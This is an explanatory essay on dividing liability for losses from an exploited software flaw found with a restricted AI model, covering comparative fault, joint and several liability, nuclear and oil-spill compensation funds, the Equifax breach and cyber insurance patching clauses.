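Suppose a security firm uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in a commercial booking program. It tells the vendor, waits 90 days without getting a patch, and publishes the flaw. Thieves use it to break into a chain of private clinics and take $500 from each of 20,000 patients, $10 million in all. Assume a new law lets the patients recover purely financial losses, which many American courts would otherwise not allow.

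The court blames four parties.

- The vendor is 60 per cent at fault because it left the report in a queue for three months.
- The clinics, as the operator, are 20 per cent at fault because they ignored published advice to switch off the affected feature.
- The security firm, as the access holder, is 15 per cent at fault. It kept to a recognised timetable but released working attack code along with its warning.
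- The model's developer is 5 per cent at fault because it knew that the firm had done this before and did nothing.

Under comparative fault, a jury sets these percentages by considering how careless each party was and how closely its conduct contributed to the harm. There is no formula, and another jury might have assigned the vendor 45 per cent. Most of the arithmetic below depends on accepting the jury's numbers.

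Under several liability, each party owes only its own share of the loss. The vendor owes $6 million, the clinics $2 million, the security firm $1.5 million and the developer $500,000. The patients have to collect from all four to recover in full.

Under joint and several liability, the patients can demand the whole $10 million from any one of the four companies. They would probably choose the developer or the vendor, whichever was richer. If they chose the developer, it would pay $10 million and could then recover $9.5 million from the other three. If all four are solvent, each ends up paying the same amount as under separate shares, and the two rules differ only in who has to collect the money.

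### When the vendor is bankrupt

Now suppose the vendor is bankrupt, with no insurance and nothing left for its creditors. Under separate shares, the patients recover $4 million, so each gets $200 of the $500 that the thieves took.

Under joint and several liability, the patients still recover everything, and the other three parties have to cover the vendor's $6 million in proportion to their own shares. Those shares were 20 per cent for the clinics, 15 for the security firm and 5 for the developer, a total of 40. The clinics therefore bear 20/40 of the whole loss, or 50 per cent ($5 million), the security firm 37.5 per cent ($3.75 million) and the developer 12.5 per cent ($1.25 million). Each owes two and a half times what it would have owed with a solvent vendor.

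Paying 12.5 per cent of the loss is hard on a developer that was 5 per cent at fault, but the alternative leaves $6 million with patients who were not at fault. Supporters of joint liability also point out that a percentage of fault measures blame, while each party's carelessness may have been necessary for the whole loss. For example, the thieves would have got nothing if the clinics had switched off the feature.

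The objection gets stronger as more parties go bankrupt. If the clinics and the security firm were bankrupt too, the developer would owe $500,000 under separate shares and the full $10 million under joint liability. Bankruptcies are a real possibility now that individual bug hunters can be access holders. A developer facing joint liability might require every access holder to carry insurance, which would protect victims but exclude some individual bug hunters.

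Many states have compromised by keeping joint liability only for a party with a large share of the fault. In Texas the threshold is generally more than 50 per cent, and in New Jersey it is 60 per cent. If the vendor is solvent, our patients could collect everything from it in either state. If it is bankrupt, none of the other parties reaches the threshold, so the patients again collect only $4 million. The compromise therefore helps victims when they need it least, because it works only if the party most to blame can pay.

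### Placing the whole loss on one party

If the developer were strictly liable, as Weil proposes, it would pay the patients the whole $10 million, and they would have one solvent company to sue.

The outcome then depends largely on whether the developer can recover from those who were careless. If it can, the result is the same as under joint liability, and the developer ends up bearing $500,000, or $1.25 million if the vendor is bankrupt. If it can't, a vendor that ignored a serious report for three months pays nothing. A developer with 1,000 access holders could cover a $10 million loss by charging each of them $10,000 more. But a volunteer project could not pay that, and the vendor in this case might not be a customer.

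Another rule would put all liability on the vendor. The patients would know whom to sue, and finders could report flaws without fear of lawsuits, which would remove the bank's incentive to keep quiet. But the clinics would have less reason to follow security advice, and if the vendor went bankrupt, the patients would get nothing.

Nuclear law has dealt with the bankruptcy problem. Companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations in the United States because one accident could ruin them, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large station must now carry $500 million of insurance, which covers anyone a court finds liable for an accident there, including the firm that built the reactor. If claims exceed that amount, all the country's reactor operators must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers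 come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what more to do for victims if claims exceed it.

Most other countries with nuclear power go further and let victims sue only the plant's operator, which is liable even if it was careful. Under this rule, which lawyers call channelling, victims do not have to establish which contractor was at fault, and contractors do not each have to buy insurance against the same accident.

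Until a patch exists, the software vendor is the closest match to the nuclear operator, because it controls the dangerous part. Suppose every vendor had to carry $4 million of insurance, and 500 vendors agreed to share any loss above that. The bankrupt vendor's insurer would pay the patients $4 million, and each vendor in the pool would pay $12,000 towards the remaining $6 million.

The table shows who finally bears the $10 million under each rule.

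| Rule | If the vendor can pay | If the vendor is bankrupt | What the patients get if it is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | Vendor $6m, operator $2m, access holder $1.5m, developer $0.5m | Operator $2m, access holder $1.5m, developer $0.5m | $4m |
| Joint and several liability | The same | Operator $5m, access holder $3.75m, developer $1.25m | $10m |
| Strict liability on the developer, with no recovery from others | Developer $10m | Developer $10m | $10m |
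| Vendor alone, uninsured | Vendor $10m | Nobody | Nothing |
| Vendor alone, with insurance and an industry pool | Insurer $4m, pool $6m | Insurer $4m, pool $6m | $10m |

The nuclear model doesn't transfer easily to software. Reactors are few and licensed, while anyone can sell a program. Serious nuclear accidents are also very rare. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry's shared layer of insurance has never paid anything. Software causes losses every week, and a single incident can be enormously expensive. CrowdStrike's faulty update alone cost well over half of what the whole nuclear scheme could pay.

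A pool also weakens the incentive to be careful, since good and bad vendors contribute the same amount. Nuclear operators partly addressed this problem after Three Mile Island by setting up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants. Software vendors might do something similar if they paid for each other's mistakes, though 500 competitors would be reluctant to show each other their code.

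The American fund for oil spills handles incentives better. A tax of a few cents a barrel finances it. The fund compensates people when the spiller doesn't, then tries to recover the money from the spiller. A software fund like this would pay the patients $10 million at once and pursue the four parties for their shares. With the vendor bankrupt, it would recover $4 million, and all the firms paying the levy would share the remaining $6 million. A levy on both vendors and AI developers would follow the principle that those who profit should pay. Somebody would still have to decide which losses qualified, because a fund that paid for every stolen password would soon run out of money.

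### How the shares should move

The 60-20-15-5 split applies when no patch arrived. The shares should change if the thieves learn of the flaw by another of the four routes. The figures below are only illustrative, and assume that the vendor wrote the code carelessly and that each party had a legal duty to do what it failed to do.

| What happened | Vendor | Operator | Access holder | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
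| Thieves struck two months after the patch | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| The vendor never released a patch | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| The access holder told nobody | 40% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Thieves stole the findings from the access holder | 25% | 5% | 60% | 10% |
| Thieves stole the findings from the developer | 25% | 5% | 0% | 70% |

The vendor keeps some blame in every row because the flaw was in its code. Its share is highest when it knew about the flaw and could have acted. The clinics bear most of the loss once they have had two months to install a patch, but little or none when only a small circle knew of the danger. The remaining 5 per cent in the theft cases reflects general precautions, such as limiting how much one intruder can reach.

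An attack after two months is an easy case, but the operator's share should be much smaller for an attack in the first few days. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers used high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Its data also show that 71 per cent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). An operator that spends those days testing the patch is behaving sensibly, even if the attack comes before it finishes. In the Rejetto case, the operator had eleven weeks before the first known attempt.

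Existing American law would probably not divide the loss as the third row does. Access holders generally have no duty to report somebody else's flaw, so the vendor would bear the access holder's 55 per cent, or the patients would if the vendor had been careful. Lawmakers could get closer to the third row's division by requiring access holders to report the serious flaws they find.

The developer's share is small except when its own systems leak or it gives the wrong person access. *After Mythos*, an April 2026 paper by the American cyber insurer Coalition, mentions reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. If one of them had used it to attack the clinics, the developer's share would have been closer to the one in the last row. The share should also rise when the developer searches code itself. The Internet Governance Project notes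 that Anthropic acts as discoverer, disclosure coordinator and gatekeeper, roles that separate parties usually fill.

### The attacker and the unpaid maintainer

The percentages so far leave out the thieves. If a jury assigns them a share of the fault, the victims can lose most of their money under separate shares, because nobody will collect the thieves' share.

Courts disagree about whether a business that carelessly fails to prevent a crime can reduce its share of the damages by assigning part of the fault to the criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in the car park of a California bar sued the bar over its poor security. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim. The appeals court accepted the split, so the bar paid only 20 per cent of the damages for pain and suffering, though California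 keeps joint liability for financial losses. In a 1997 case about a shooting outside a shop, Florida's Supreme Court held that such a business can't reduce its share this way.

If a court assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to the thieves who stole from the clinics and applied separate shares to the whole loss, the other four parties would owe $2.5 million between them. With the vendor bankrupt, the patients would receive only $1 million, or $50 each. Florida's rule seems better for cases like this one, because vendors and clinics should guard against thieves, and a party shouldn't pay less when the danger it was supposed to prevent occurs. The EU's product liability rules lead to the same result for the vendor.

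Suppose instead that a volunteer had written the clinics' booking program as free software, with no vendor. Hardly anyone thinks the volunteer should pay. A volunteer who was not careless has no share of the fault, so the clinics, the security firm and the developer divide the whole $10 million, as they do under joint liability when the vendor is bankrupt. If the volunteer was careless but the law excuses volunteers, some states would still assign the volunteer a share of the fault, and under separate shares the patients would not recover that part of their loss.

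A company that sells a product containing the free code can take on the volunteer's share, as it does under the EU's rules. The gap is widest for free software that operators install themselves. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a massive flaw in PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). PHP is free, and it runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. Victims of an attack on a PHP site would have no PHP vendor to sue, so an industry fund would help them more than any rule on dividing fault.

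### Operators who patch late

The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, is the best-known case of an operator failing to install an available patch. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. Its maintainers released a fix in early March, and the government sent out a warning within days. Equifax's policy required staff to install such a patch within 48 hours, but they did not find the vulnerable system. Attackers began taking data through it in mid-May and got the personal details of about 147 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

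Most of those people were not Equifax's customers. It had collected their data from lenders, much as a vendor's software may hold the records of patients unknown to the vendor. A federal judge in Atlanta let consumers' negligence claims go ahead in January 2019, and that July Equifax agreed to a settlement with regulators and consumers that included up to $425 million for the victims. That is an average of no more than $2.90 a person. The settlement set aside $31 million for people who wanted cash instead of credit monitoring, so most of them got far less than the advertised $125.

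In practice Equifax bore all the legal responsibility. The volunteers who maintained Struts paid nothing, and neither did the four Chinese military officers whom American prosecutors charged with the theft in 2020. The division between Equifax and the volunteers seems about right, because Equifax had the fix for about ten weeks and only needed to install it, which made it the least-cost avoider by a wide margin.

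Late patching is common. In a September survey of 1,300 security leaders, 54 per cent admitted that their organisation knowingly leaves serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes (Hinton, 2026, *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open*). The figure was 66 per cent at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, and 27 per cent at those below $250 million. The survey's sponsor, Chainguard, sells hardened software components and benefits from alarming results, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate this failing.

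A company's reasons for leaving a flaw unpatched would matter to a jury. Among smaller companies, 59 per cent blamed the difficulty of testing patches, against 45 per cent of the largest. Among larger companies, 46 per cent said that revenue-earning work comes first. Difficulty in testing is a decent excuse for a short delay. Choosing revenue over a fix also affects other people's safety, and would often be negligent under the Hand formula if patients' losses were counted. A large company that formally accepts such risks also has a written list of the flaws it left open.

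The operator's own claim is also reduced by its share of the fault. Suppose the clinics lost $5 million in cancelled bookings and sued the vendor, whose licence, unusually, did not exclude the claim. If they were 20 per cent at fault, they would recover $4 million in most states. In the two-month case, where they are 70 per cent at fault, they would recover $1.5 million in states such as California and New York, which only reduce the award, and nothing in states that bar a claimant who is mostly to blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, being even 1 per cent at fault can defeat a negligence claim.

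### What cyber insurers are doing

Whatever the rule, an insurer often pays. Equifax's insurance paid it $125 million. Cyber insurance commonly covers both the operator's own losses and its liability to people such as the patients, so the terms of the clinics' policy could determine whether the patients receive the clinics' share of the compensation.

Some insurers reduce their cover for operators who patch late. Chubb (2021) describes an optional clause that gives policyholders 45 days to patch a flaw after it appears in the US government's public database. The policyholder's share of the loss then rises at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days, and Equifax would have been past the first of these.

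Some insurers have stricter clauses. Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs* (CVEs are publicly listed vulnerabilities) describes a large American insurer that excludes any loss from a flaw scoring above 8 out of 10 for severity if the customer hasn't installed the patch within three weeks. The Struts flaw scored close to 10, so Equifax would have had no cover under that clause. Another insurer gradually reduces its payments from 100 per cent of the claim to zero.

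Coalition refuses to use such exclusions. In July 2025 it calculated that 61,764 vulnerabilities would meet the 8-out-of-10 test, of which attackers were known to have used only 732, about 1 per cent. Around 60 per cent of its policyholders had at least one. A small business would have to find and fix thousands of harmless flaws to be sure of its cover. Coalition prefers to warn customers about the few flaws that matter, and cuts the part of a loss they must pay themselves if, among other things, they fix critical ones within 30 days of its warning. Coalition was advertising its own product, but the numbers support its objection, and the many flaws AI has found since then have strengthened it.

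These exclusions can also hurt the patients. If the clinics owe $2 million and a late-patching clause halves their cover, they have to find $1 million themselves, which a small chain might not manage. The clause encourages operators to patch before an attack, but after one it can reduce compensation for the patients the duty to patch was supposed to protect.

Insurers also check what customers said about patching. In 2015 Columbia Casualty went to court to avoid paying for a data breach at Cottage Health System, a hospital group in California. Hinton reports that one of its arguments relied on the hospital group's statement that it regularly checked and maintained its security patches. A clinic that makes the same statement without checking that it is true could lose its cover, even if the flaw was recent.

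None of these clauses depends on whether AI found the flaw. Airmic, an association of risk managers, says policies do not typically exclude AI itself, but conditions about known vulnerabilities may matter more after Mythos. It lists how quickly a company fixes critical flaws first among the things insurers are likely to ask about. The consultancy Forrester predicted soon after Glasswing's launch that the first big loss would lead insurers to exclude AI-found flaws left unfixed past a deadline. Such a clause would be awkward to apply, because an operator can't always tell who or what found a flaw, and an attacker can use it either way.

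Most insurance policies do not mention AI. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects arguments over whether standard terms such as "malicious act" cover an attack that no human directly carried out. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND reached a similar view after reviewing insurers' official filings, and found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI losses. An ambiguous policy may still pay, since American courts usually read unclear wording against the insurer, but a lawsuit over wording can keep victims waiting for years.

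Insurers worry more about one flaw affecting thousands of customers at once. Chubb sets separate limits for what it calls widespread events, including attacks through severe flaws in popular software. A clinic might have $5 million of cover for an ordinary break-in but $1 million for a widespread event. If the booking program were widely used, the lower limit could apply, leaving half of the clinics' $2 million share uninsured.

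Coalition's chief executive argued in April that Mythos did not make cyber risk uninsurable. He said insurers had survived NotPetya and Log4j partly because not everyone runs the same software and because skilled attackers were scarce. He thought AI would test the second protection, and that a regional hospital, once hardly worth a skilled criminal's time, could become a profitable target. He considered it possible that private insurers would keep covering ordinary break-ins while losses from mass attacks moved to special limits or government support. The arrangement for mass attacks would look much like Price-Anderson.

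The evidence so far is mixed. Beazley Security's *AI drives 36% surge in disclosed vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security arm of a large insurer, found that published flaws rose by 36 per cent in the second quarter, while flaws newly confirmed as exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Stolen passwords and other credentials were behind 67 per cent of the ransomware cases the firm investigated. The firm's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service doubled in the next quarter, from 14 to 28 per cent. The firm doesn't say how many of the exploited flaws AI had found, so the rise may be due more to attackers' methods than to defenders' discoveries.

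The PHP flaws will be a larger test. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that details leaked online while researchers were racing to fix them. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out on 21 October, and there have since been millions. Yet few insurance claims had arrived by early November, according to *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026). Coalition's chief underwriting officer, Tiago Henriques, says that crashing a vulnerable server takes an afternoon but taking control of one takes weeks or months, and that the ransom note comes weeks after the break-in. Researchers have used AI to build working exploits in a week, which gives some reason to doubt the longer estimate.

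If the claims do come, many will involve operators who were slow to update. Only about a third of the PHP installations that outsiders can identify run versions covered by the official fixes. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of its flaws that attackers are known to exploit, nearly twice Chubb's grace period. An insurer that pays such a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever else was at fault, but PHP has no vendor to sue.
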